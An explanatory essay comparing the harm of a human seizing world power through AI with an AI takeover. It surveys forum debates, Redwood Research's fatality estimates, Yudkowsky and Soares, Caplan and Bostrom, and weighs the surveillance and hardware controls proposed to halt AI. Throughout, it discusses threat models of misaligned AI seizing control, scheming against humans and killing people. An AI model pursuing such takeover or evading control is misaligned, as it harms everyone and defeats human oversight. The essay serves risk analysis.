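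Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, discussed the same weakness in the LessWrong thread. He thought Davidson would be right if developers kept training models mainly to predict text, with a small amount of human feedback. But he expected them to rely much more on rewarding successful outcomes, as OpenAI had done with its reasoning model o1, and he thought this would probably make alignment much harder. Davidson replied that the difficulty of alignment affects how likely a takeover is, and when he asked whether it also affects how bad one would be, Hubinger said it affects both.

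His answer matters because a takeover is evidence that alignment was hard. Suppose someone is 80% confident that alignment is easy, and thinks that AI would take over in 5% of easy worlds and 50% of hard ones (the numbers are again invented). AI then takes over in an easy world with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%, and in a hard world with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. If a takeover happens, the chance that alignment was hard is 10 out of 14, or about 71%. If a takeover in an easy world keeps half the value of a free future, V, and a takeover in a hard world keeps none, the expected value after an AI takeover is about 14% of V. Without updating on the takeover, the estimate would be 40%.

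Another contributor to the thread went further and said that a takeover would hardly change his opinion of the AI's values, because he already expected a system capable of takeover to have more or less random goals. This contradicts the earlier calculation's assumption that the average AI is better than the average person. A third contributor thought that developers could still control a system's values through its training data, even with heavy use of outcome rewards, for instance by making text that illustrates human values part of the first stage of training. But he knew of nobody doing this on a large scale.

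### Deliberate cruelty

The worst fear about a human ruler is that he would enjoy causing suffering. Davidson thinks people are more likely than AI systems to do evil out of sadism or revenge, and he links this to "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A machine with alien goals would have no such motive. Bostrom's calculating machine would kill everyone in its way but would have no reason to keep them alive in pain.

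A contributor to the thread argued from instrumental convergence that making people suffer, unlike gathering resources, helps with very few goals. People, however, inflict suffering out of envy, spite, religious dogma or a belief in just punishment, and some argue that suffering gives life meaning. A ruler who was not a sadist could therefore build something close to a permanent hell while believing that he was doing justice.

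This argument is strongest if the AI's goals are alien, which Davidson doubts. A system that learned its values from human writing and cares about people could care about them in a distorted way, and one contributor to the thread thought that partial alignment might lead to something worse than extinction. Davidson answers that developers will try not to encourage cruelty, and they surely will. But that reassurance depends on the training working, and a takeover would show that at least part of it had failed.

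Absolute power might make a dictator kinder. Davidson notes that people with dark-triad traits often harm others because they benefit from it. A ruler with secure power and enormous wealth would gain less from doing so, as 80,000 Hours also suggests.

The same security would remove the practical reasons for being kind. A contributor to the thread pointed out that Hitler protected his inner circle while carrying out a genocide, probably because he needed its cooperation. The contributor found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines that suited him better. This was a response to a common claim among those who prefer a human ruler, that a human would at least keep human beings and human values in existence. Others replied that, beyond food and safety, what people want mostly involves other people, so even a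 tyrant would want some around. But he might want them around to fear him. No one has ever held that much power, so we cannot tell from history which motives a ruler would keep.

Human rulers might not insist on human survival. Forethought's newsletter version of *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* refers to a 2024 essay by Critch on "successionism", his name for the view that human extinction does not matter in itself. A ruler who held this view might deliberately hand the world to machines.

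The possibility of a sadistic dictator can make human dictatorship worse on average than AI takeover, but only if his world would be bad enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine out of ten human dictators would preserve half the value V of a free future, and that the tenth would create a world as bad as a free future is good. The average value T is then 0.9 × 0.5V − 0.1 × V = 0.35V. If an AI takeover leaves nothing of value, the loss from dictatorship is 0.65 times the loss from takeover (r = 0.65), so the AI is worse. If the tenth dictator's world is instead five times as bad, T falls to −0.05V and r rises to 1.05, which makes the human dictator slightly worse.

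How much value the AI would preserve matters just as much. If an AI takeover would preserve 40% of V, as Davidson's optimism about its values might suggest, even the milder sadist gives r = 0.65 / 0.6, or about 1.08. So someone fairly hopeful about the AI can reach Davidson's conclusion without believing in hells many times worse than paradise is good.

One contributor to the thread argued that power-hungry people have strong preferences about those around them but rarely care what happens in other galaxies. A dictator might then make life terrible wherever he could see it, and somewhat worse than it would otherwise be wherever his orders could arrive quickly, while most of the universe did well. On this view, a human takeover would lose only a small part of a future spread across many galaxies, and r would be far below 1.

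The reply was that many people have ugly political beliefs about how everyone ought to live. A ruler who cared only about himself would also have no reason to leave distant galaxies to other people. He could send out self-replicating probes to collect all the matter in reach and use it to stay alive for as long as physics allowed. The two sides disagree about whether he would let anyone leave.

### Mistakes

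Davidson also thinks a human ruler would be more likely to ruin the future by mistake, which he calls "a very big deal". One of his examples is the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom's idea that some technology might destroy civilisation unless there is much stronger control over its use. A ruler who failed to understand this could allow such a technology to do so. A ruler could also mishandle threats and binding commitments when dealing with other powerful agents. An AI able to seize the world would presumably be intelligent enough to avoid errors this serious.

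The argument's weak point is that a human who took over the world using AI would have an extremely capable adviser. Davidson grants that someone who followed its advice could handle these problems equally well, so the argument applies only to rulers too vain or suspicious to listen. They may be common among those who seize power, since the self-obsession that makes a person want to rule the world could also make him a poor listener.

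A reader who commented on Forethought's newsletter version pointed out that small errors by a very capable system could cause failures that humans lack the skill to stop. An AI would make fewer mistakes in pursuing its goals, but if those goals were slightly wrong, its efficiency would make the result worse.

### Which people and which AI systems

The answer may depend on the decision being made. A contributor to the thread said that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average future under human-controlled AI with the average future under AI control, without assuming that human control goes well. Another wanted to compare only worlds in which alignment barely fails with worlds in which it barely succeeds, because those are the worlds that a little more work would change. An almost-aligned AI is more likely than the average AI usurper to have kept some human values,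 which makes its rule less bad. This favours Davidson's view, but alignment work could still be used to improve the values of AI systems that people fail to control.

How bad a human takeover would be depends on who gets the chance to seize power. If AI companies guard their models poorly, it may be someone willing and able to break into large companies or governments. One contributor to the thread expected the typical result to be worse than the typical AI takeover. If security is strong, the people controlling the most powerful AI would probably be a much better group, but any AI that took over would still be one willing to scheme against humans. In that case, the contributor thought the argument for preferring an AI takeover no longer held.

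## The view that misaligned AI is the greater danger

Davidson was arguing against a view that many of his readers already held. In the LessWrong thread on his note, one reader recalled that people on the site had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better than an AI takeover. The reader thought Davidson's own arguments also supported that conclusion, though with significant uncertainty.

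Some arguments for this view are about how bad a dictatorship would be compared with an AI takeover, so they are relevant to the loss ratio r. Others are reasons to think that a permanent totalitarian regime is unlikely to arise.

Human takeover is also easily confused with totalitarianism, which is only one of its possible outcomes. If most people who seized the world would rule mildly, the average human takeover would be less bad than it seemed. Permanent totalitarianism would be less likely, because fewer takeovers would lead to it, but it would be just as bad if it happened.

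### Who would survive

An AI takeover could kill everyone, whereas a human dictator probably would not. A contributor to the thread argued that almost no competent person aims for human extinction. An AI with goals its makers did not intend might not aim for it either, but many such goals would still lead to extinction because people would be in the way.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is the most detailed attempt to estimate the death toll, though it presents its numbers as guesses. The main danger is industrial expansion, in which AI systems with all the power might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. If they had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually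 reach, so even a very slight concern for people might be enough to save them.

Redwood Research puts the chance that the AIs would have at least this slight concern at about 85%. The concern might come from their training, or from trade with other civilisations that cared about humans. Redwood also sees about a 20% chance that slight concern would fail to save people, for instance because rival AIs were racing one another or neglected such a small priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that slight concern exists and suffices. Allowing also for AIs that care a lot about people or don't want to expand quickly, Redwood puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at about 15%. Fighting during the takeover and AIs that actively want people dead bring the total chance of extinction to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, it expects about a third of people to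 die, so on average about half of everyone alive would die. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover closer to 50% than 99%.

These figures depend mostly on the 85%. A reader of the Redwood notes put that figure at 10–15% at most, and gave only about 1% to concern that came from training. The reader argued that making an AI care about people for their own sake would require alignment to go very well, in which case there would have been no takeover. If this is right, the chance of extinction is probably above 80%.

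Slight concern for people might also protect them less than it seems to. The same reader imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. It would give up as many as eight million stars to spare all eight billion people alive. But if it could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy, with about a hundred billion stars. This AI would give up the solar system to save humanity, but not a galaxy. Whether an AI with slight concern for people would give up a small share of its resources for them depends on whether it cares less about each extra star as it gets more of them, and nobody knows that.

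Davidson's readers argued that a dictator may want people around him, but AI companions might satisfy him instead. No ruler has had that choice, so contributors could only guess what one would do. One predicted that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any person, so an uncaring ruler might replace his human peers with them. Another guessed that the desire for human company is too deep for most people to accept this.

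How much all this lowers r depends on whose loss counts. Suppose that only people now alive count, and that a tyrant would kill a tenth of them and take away half the value of the others' remaining lives. The total loss would be 55%. If an AI takeover killed half of all people and took away a quarter of the value of the survivors' remaining lives, the loss would be 62.5%, and r would be 0.88. If it killed nine-tenths and the survivors still lost a quarter, r would be about 0.59.

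For someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, the death toll changes r very little. The survivors of an AI takeover might live in a shelter, or as computer copies of their minds, while the AI used everything else. Redwood Research says that raising the chance of extinction from 10% to 90% should not change what people do much, because a takeover would make the future much less good either way.

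### Shared tastes and unlimited wealth

Davidson grants that most humans value happiness, games, love, pleasure and friendship, though some also want awful things. A world arranged to suit one person, even a bad one, would therefore probably contain some things that others would recognise as good. Nobody can be as confident that a world arranged to suit an AI would.

Davidson considers the possibility that an AI's values would become strange as it learned more. People a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, a view that did not survive later scientific and intellectual progress, and an AI's values might change just as much. He gives this point little weight because human values could change in the same way if humans stayed in control. A ruler might also change himself. One contributor to the thread asked whether a human brain that ran the world through AI infrastructure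 and brain implants would become good, bad or "just alien and weird". The argument from shared tastes is strongest for a ruler who remains recognisably human.

Wealth gives a further reason for hope. Davidson and 80,000 Hours both suggest that a secure and extremely rich ruler would gain little from harming people. He might also be able to help others a great deal while giving up little of his wealth. Suppose his satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his wealth, so that each doubling pleases him equally, and that he values everyone else's wealth in the same way but gives it one hundredth of the weight. He would then prefer to give away about 1% of what he has. Even if he controlled only the Milky Way, that would be about a billion stars, or one for every eight people alive today.

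The example is more plausible because this ruler is far from generous. A contributor to the thread objected that people in rich countries keep striving for more and share little with strangers. Standards rise with wealth, so air conditioning, which would have seemed an absurd thing to need two hundred years ago, now seems basic in a hot climate. But a ruler could be insatiable in this sense and still give away 1%, because each extra star would mean so little to him. The hope fails if he does not care about other people at all, or if he enjoys their fear. He might also keep control of whatever he gave them and take it back when he liked.

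The same calculation would work for an AI that cared slightly about people and valued additional resources less the more it had. A human dictator has the advantage that people commonly value resources this way, while an AI might value the billionth galaxy as much as the first.

For people now alive, this argument could make a human takeover much better than an AI takeover. The argument is weaker for the long-term future, because the ruler in the example keeps 99% of everything. If he spends it on monuments to himself, nearly all of the future's value is lost, and r against extinction is about 0.99. r would be much lower only if his projects involved large numbers of people living good lives. If wealth made the regime mild enough, it would no longer be totalitarian, so in that case the argument is a reason to lower the probability of permanent totalitarianism but not to change r.

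The argument depends on what sort of person the ruler is likely to be. William MacAskill, like Davidson, thinks the struggle for power favours people with dark-triad traits, so he expects a global dictator to have worse values than would be ideal. One of his readers doubted this for a takeover that relied on AI, which might require less political manoeuvring and will to dominate others, and more technical understanding and appreciation of the stakes. A company founder might therefore have an advantage over a party boss. The reader thought it unclear whether the likely dictator would have worse values than the average person, partly because he had a low opinion of the average person's values.

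They are partly using different standards, since a dictator could easily have worse values than would be ideal and still have better values than most people. Neither standard is quite right for deciding whether to prevent a dictatorship, because the alternative is a world in which many people share power and bargain with one another, and that world might do better or worse than its average member would do alone. When the alternative is AI takeover, the dictator should be compared with the AI. Most of the historical evidence about dictators who came to power through armies and parties supports MacAskill, but there is no historical evidence about anyone who took power mainly through control of AI.

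### Ways back

A human ruler might be easier to recover from. A contributor to the thread on Davidson's note argued that all but the worst human takeovers would be much easier to recover from than most AI takeovers, since other people can influence a human ruler's mind and morals in many ways that we understand fairly well. Another gave reasons for preferring Stalin to "Clippy", a nickname for an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Stalin had to sleep, needed other people's approval, had one body that someone could harm, and would eventually die. His children might also have wanted things to go well for everyone.

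A ruler with superhuman AI would ask it how to stay in power. It might keep him alive indefinitely, guard him against assassins and replace the friends who could have changed his mind. The first contributor accepted this but still thought that a human would be easier to kill or persuade than a superintelligent AI. That seems right, but the difference could be small, because a human ruler whose AI did all the guarding would be nearly as hard to remove as an AI that ruled on its own behalf.

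Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of fully recovering from a human takeover and a 2% chance of fully recovering from an AI takeover, and the future is worth nothing without a full recovery. A human takeover then loses 80% of the future's expected value and an AI takeover loses 98%, so the human takeover is about 82% as bad.

However, the ratio does not apply to permanent totalitarianism. A regime with a 20% chance of falling early would not count as permanent on most definitions, and by the time a regime does count, most chances of recovery are gone. The possibility of recovery therefore mainly makes a human takeover less likely to become permanent, whereas extinction rules out recovery immediately. In the exchange about whether Hitler might have killed 95% of humanity, one contributor saw little ethical difference between that outcome and extinction, because the survivors would have had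 no power. Another thought the two outcomes were extremely different, because the survivors' world could still change for the better.

MacAskill doubts that a ruler would ever change his mind. He argues that people make moral progress partly by arguing with one another and having to defend their views in public, and a dictator can avoid both. Stalin's need for approval did not make him listen to critics. If MacAskill is right, the usual ways of changing a person's morals would not work on the ruler, even though his would be the only morals that mattered.

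MacAskill also thinks concentrated power would lose the benefits of trade between people with different values. He doubts that most people will ever converge on the best moral views, but where many groups hold power, those with good but unusual views can bargain for what they care about most and give up what they care about less. If one group cared mainly about preserving the Earth and another about settling distant galaxies, both could get most of what they wanted. Under a dictator with mistaken views, people with better views would have nothing to bargain with.

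The reader who questioned MacAskill's view of dictators also questioned this, because AI systems designed to persuade might replace human debate even in a free society and so break the poorly understood process behind past moral progress. Like 80,000 Hours, the reader thought a wise ruler might encourage moral reflection. The reader accepted that divided power seems to have been better for moral progress in the past, but wasn't sure this would continue.

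None of this makes a dictatorship worse than an AI takeover, because an AI that ignored people would also end human moral progress, and nobody could trade with it unless they had something it wanted. MacAskill's argument implies that a dictatorship is worse than a free world, which raises r towards 1. It would raise r above 1 only if the AI were more open to correction than the dictator. One contributor to the thread asked Claude Sonnet 3.6, an Anthropic model from 2024, whether a more powerful version of itself would serve as humanity's guardian for a fixed term. It replied that it would work to make itself unnecessary and hand power back, which is weak evidence because it had no power to give up. The same contributor saw an advantage in an AI that never changed, because power could not corrupt it. Another would not trust an AI that kept learning or improving itself to stay trustworthy for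 long.

### Whether anyone could steer it

All the arguments so far assume that a human ruler could control the AI that keeps him in power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think this is false for superhuman AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humans would by default lose control of such a system (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, quotes their central claim that everyone will die if any company or group, anywhere in the world, builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. On this view, a dictator would lose control of the system just as a democracy or a company would.

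On this view, it is too early to worry about who will hold power after superintelligence, because no human will hold it. The view also undermines the common argument that America must build the most powerful AI first or China will trap the world in a permanent communist dictatorship. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the only winner of such a race would be the superintelligence. People who argue for racing expect superintelligence to defeat the armed forces of any great power, but if it could do that, it could also defeat the state that built it if that state lost control.

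If humans are unlikely to keep control of superhuman AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, permanent totalitarianism is less probable but no less bad. Suppose that someone builds superhuman AI, that losing control of it always means an AI takeover, and that one in five of those who keep control would set up a permanent tyranny. If the chance of keeping control is 50%, the probability of tyranny is 10% and that of AI takeover is 50%, so tyranny would have to be more than 5 times as bad as takeover to have the larger expected loss. If the chance of keeping control is 10%, the probabilities are 2% and 90%, and tyranny would have to be more than 45 times as bad. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept all of Davidson's claims about human cruelty and still put nearly all their effort into preventing AI takeover.

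A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that its thesis remains unproven because it depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If alignment turns out to be manageable, the AI's obedience is what would make a dictator dangerous. The question of who holds power would then become urgent as soon as the technical problem is solved, which would be late to start thinking about it.

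The period before superhuman AI matters most for totalitarianism, because a government might be able to watch and police a population with weaker systems that it can control. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about systems more capable than any human, and their remedy would leave the weaker ones in place. They want an international halt to research that could lead to superintelligence, with treaties and monitoring of computing hardware. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an online essay about their book, they think this is feasible because any leader, in China, Russia or the United States, has an interest in not dying "along with their families". A dictator who shared that fear could sign and keep the treaty while continuing to rule with the AI he already had.

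## The view that precautions against catastrophe lead to totalitarianism

Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would need somebody to enforce it, and some writers fear that the enforcer would become a tyrant. Caplan made this argument in general form in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He warned that uniting the world against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats themselves.

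### Caplan's case against world government

Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes softened mainly because new leaders stopped believing in the system, often after seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from abroad and eventually falls so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. It therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to the outside world and growing weak.

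A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because it would have no neighbours to fall behind. Stagnation would even help it, since a ruler can follow the rule "avoid all change" more easily than he can work out which changes are dangerous. Caplan thought a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century, since none would make the others look bad. In such a world, the danger to the rulers would be secession, because a new country might liberalise.

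Caplan expected world government to come from democracies uniting voluntarily over a few centuries, not from conquest, much as the countries of the European Union had already moved perhaps halfway to a regional government. Shared dangers would speed this up. In his main example, governments decide that negotiating a separate treaty for every environmental problem is hopeless, so they sign a general one, put economic pressure on countries that refuse to join, and set up a global agency to enforce it. Environmental rules affect the whole economy, so the agency ends up running much of its members' domestic policy.

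Fear also helps totalitarian movements directly. Before taking power, they all claim that the world has become intolerable and that people must change it by any means. Caplan therefore thinks the risk rises whenever a large movement believes in a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert, and he mentions a possible "Green totalitarianism". He gives surveillance a small role, because Stalin's successors kept the Soviet Union in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and because a camera cannot identify an official who has privately lost his faith. He worries more that frightened people will consent to unification. The argument that they would also consent to constant surveillance comes mostly from Bostrom.

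He put the probability of a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years or more at 5%. He put it at 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and at 0.1% if the number does not fall. If these figures describe cause and effect, uniting the world under one government adds about 25 percentage points to the risk. A world government formed to stop an AI takeover would then have to cut the probability of takeover by about 25 points to break even, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad (r = 1). But a regime that lasts a thousand years need not be permanent. If only one in five of these regimes were permanent, and the others did no lasting damage, a cut of 5 points would be enough.

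Caplan argues that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He says that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich anyway, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. He accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. He also doesn't want to block new technology, and thinks it would be madness to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk from the secret police in a thousand years. He would let individuals use new technologies freely, scrutinise governments that use them, and keep many governments competing. Countries could trade freely without uniting politically.

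Poverty is a poor guide to extinction, however, because a government that wrongly waits for growth to end poverty can change its policy later, which is impossible after extinction. The historical record is also biased because it contains only dangers that people survived. Caplan's better argument for caution is that tyrannies are bad at foreseeing disasters because they treat bad news as disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. If a world government set up to prevent an AI takeover decayed into tyranny, it could fail to notice one because engineers would be afraid to report that a system was misbehaving.

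The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also argues that nobody could emigrate from a world government, and that global problems do not require one. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, endorsed Caplan's chapter but thought the chance of a world government turning totalitarian within a century or two was far less than 50%, though still high enough to matter. By contrast, Hughes (2008) complained in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* of a libertarian bias among people who study catastrophes, and said that they must weigh the risks of government against the risks of anarchy.

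In letters to Caplan, Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that if it later became totalitarian, no free country would be left outside it. Bostrom also suggested that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought modern communications made it very unlikely that anyone could keep a monopoly on such a breakthrough long enough to do this.

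### The vulnerable world

Bostrom fears that a divided world may not survive its inventions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

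He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, for instance by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A ban on nuclear physics could not keep the method secret for long, because any able student might rediscover it, and no government could confiscate all the world's glass and metal. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would destroy many cities.

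The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are involved.
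- People have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Persuading or curing half the people in the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk only slightly, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one such person to devastate civilisation or a hundred thousand. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within any power of ten over a range of three to six powers, halving the group removes 5% to 10% of the risk, because it shifts the group's size by only 0.3 of one power. This matches Bostrom's own estimate. He therefore thinks that only two things would give general protection: policing good enough to stop almost every attack before it happens,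 and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate.

To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that watching everybody on Earth would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

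He thinks frightened people might accept this. After terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, there would probably be strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But waiting until then could be fatal, because the system would take years to build and a discovery could spread in days. One answer is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused.

Bostrom admits that building such a system would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. Surveillance could protect despots from revolt, help an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular ways of life, and make everyone more timid. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments through which people would discover a better way to live. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree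 before the system runs, and letting officials see only the information they legitimately need. He also argues that starting a careful project in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by making a reckless project during a crisis less likely. He gives no overall judgement in the paper on whether such powers would be desirable.

Part of the dispute with Caplan comes from how Bostrom defines devastation. The term covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a halving of world output for more than a decade. Humanity could recover from an event of that size. At today's population, 15% is about 1.2 billion deaths. A 1% chance of permanent tyranny is equivalent to an expected loss of 10^14 lives, on Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^16 future lives and assuming that life under the tyranny is worth nothing. For someone who counts future people equally,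 preventing a single devastation of that size would not justify even a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. The case for the panopticon is much stronger if the black ball would kill everyone, a stricter version of the hypothesis that Bostrom mentions but does not rely on. Misaligned superintelligence might be such a technology.

### Whether stopping AI would take a police state

Bostrom mentions AI in a note, as an example of a danger that arises when a few powerful actors have reason to do something destructive. In a race to build superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He doubts that watching citizens would help with this kind of danger, and thinks it could worsen conflict between states. An agreement among the few actors would be enough. Universal monitoring would become relevant only if AI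 became so cheap that almost anyone could build a dangerous system.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett concluded that an indefinite pause would probably need a world government, and that keeping it up for more than a few decades might well take a "global police state". He estimated that the computing needed to train human-level AI might eventually cost only about $1 million at 2023 prices. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945, and one study of computer vision found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. An international ban that raised the price of hardware by 1,000% might therefore delay human-level AI by only a decade. Stopping algorithmic progress would be even harder, because small teams find many of the improvements and publish them freely.

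Barnett also expects countries to cheat. Governments have tried for years to get rid of tax havens and have failed, because each country gains by becoming one. The gains from AI could be far larger, so some countries would refuse to join a pause, and the others might have to go to war to make them. He thinks a totalitarian culture could also outlast the pause, much as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

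His objection applies only to a long pause. He thinks many other kinds of AI regulation may be desirable, and does not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He agrees that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. He did not think the evidence showed this, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. That judgement rests partly on how a 2023 chatbot behaved, so someone who accepts the rest of his argument could support a long pause after seeing more dangerous systems. Nora Belrose reached a firmer conclusion in *AI pause will likely backfire*, writing that the powers needed to enforce a global pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

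The comparison with tax havens may overstate how hard it would be to get countries to cooperate. A tax haven does not endanger its own citizens, whereas a country that builds a misaligned superintelligence might kill them along with everyone else. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back.

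Let 1 be the value to a country of a future it leads, x the value of a future its rival leads, and 0 the value of extinction. If both hold back, there is a 10% risk of extinction, and otherwise the future is worth the average of 1 and x. When the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to the country and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + x)/2, so holding back is better whenever x is above about 0.11. If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, since 0.5 is more than 0.4x. Both holding back and both rushing are therefore stable outcomes, and a country that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same without a world government forcing it to. A government that thought its rival would impose a permanent tyranny would put x near or below zero, and would rush.

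Carlsmith warns that real governments may not reason this way. Governments that don't believe in the danger will rush anyway. His model also works much better for two great powers than for thousands of companies and individuals. If dangerous AI became as cheap as Barnett expects, one person who doubted the danger could cause a disaster.

The best-known person to connect AI safety with tyranny is Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the surveillance and data-analysis company Palantir. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, quoted by Matthew d'Ancona, he said that people who discuss existential risks should also discuss the risk of a "one-world totalitarian state", because world government is the usual political answer to the other risks. Thiel puts this in Christian terms. He expects the Antichrist to gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon. According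 to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, he described Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He thinks they are arguing for a world government that would stop science.

Thiel developed the idea in two essays with Sam Wolfe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the second, in which the future tyrant is a kindly administrator who promises peace and safety. In the essay, he needs AI moratoriums, worldwide treaties and harmonised regulation to rule, and campaigners unknowingly build them for him. Thiel also has an economic reason for opposing regulation. According to *EA as Antichrist*, a forum post that sets out his argument without taking sides, he thinks stagnation leads to conflict over limited resources and that AI is the only likely source of technological growth in the near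 future.

Without the theology, much of Thiel's argument is Caplan's, with AI researchers in place of environmentalists. Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his companies. This is a good reason to check Thiel's claims, but it does not make them false. His claim that such a tyrant would hold back science is plausible, since Caplan also thinks stagnation would help a world tyranny. His weakest step is to treat every kind of regulation as part of the same structure. An outside audit of an AI company does little to bring about a world government, but a global agency with its own police would do a great deal. Douthat raised another difficulty when he suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use Palantir's surveillance technology.

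### Watching data centres and watching people

Proposals to restrain AI differ greatly in what they would require. At the mild end, Carlsmith favours national rules that require a company to show that a dangerous system is safe, and a neutral third party to agree, before the company goes ahead. Commercial flight and nuclear power already work roughly like this. Between countries, he suggests treaties, inspections by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls. Governments can control the supply of chips, because developers of the most advanced AI need huge numbers of them from a very specific supply chain.

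Some proposals go further. "Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities", by Peter Barnett (a different writer from Matthew Barnett), Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what a halt would need. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) lists their measures as chip tracking, centralised data centres, limits on algorithms, and surveillance and shut-off switches built into the hardware, and calls this an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". But these measures differ greatly in how many people they affect, and they also differ in who could abuse them and how they might end.

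| Measure | Whom it watches | Who could abuse it | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| National safety licences | AI companies | One government | Lawmakers repeal it |
| International inspection of large data centres | Operators of perhaps a few hundred sites | The inspectors, or the states that control them | A country expels the inspectors |
| Tracked chips with remote shut-off | Everyone who owns advanced chips | Whoever can switch them off | Owners replace the chips |
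| One authorised project for all advanced AI | The project's staff | The project's leaders | Outsiders would have to force it |
| Limits on AI research | Researchers, and later perhaps anyone who writes code | Police and censors | Lawmakers repeal it, if people may still argue for that |
| Freedom tags | Everybody | Whoever receives the recordings | Possibly never |

Inspecting data centres would be far cheaper and less intrusive than monitoring people. As a rough estimate, if 300 sites each needed 50 inspectors at $200,000 a year, the inspectorate would have 15,000 staff and cost $3 billion a year. Tagging eight billion people at Bostrom's price would cost about $1.1 trillion. More importantly, inspectors need to know how much computing a site does and for what broad purpose, which reveals almost nothing about what any citizen says or believes. A government could not use such a system to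 find dissidents unless it also let the inspectors read the data stored at the sites.

A precaution can concentrate power even if it involves little surveillance. An authorised project to build all advanced AI would not threaten anyone's privacy, but its leaders would control the most powerful technology in the world, with no rival to check them. Carlsmith worries most about this kind of concentration. He also thinks restraint should leave room for safety research, which needs access to advanced systems, and this pushes governments towards centralised projects. A complete halt would avoid the concentration because nobody would get the powerful AI, but it would also stop much of the research that might make such AI safe.

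Remote shut-off switches are dangerous for a similar reason. Whoever controls them could threaten to shut down hospitals, banks or a rival country's army, without spying on anyone. Bostrom's suggestion for surveillance would work well here. A shut-off could require the consent of several governments that distrust one another, so that no single government could use it as a weapon. But this would also slow its use in an emergency, when speed might matter most.

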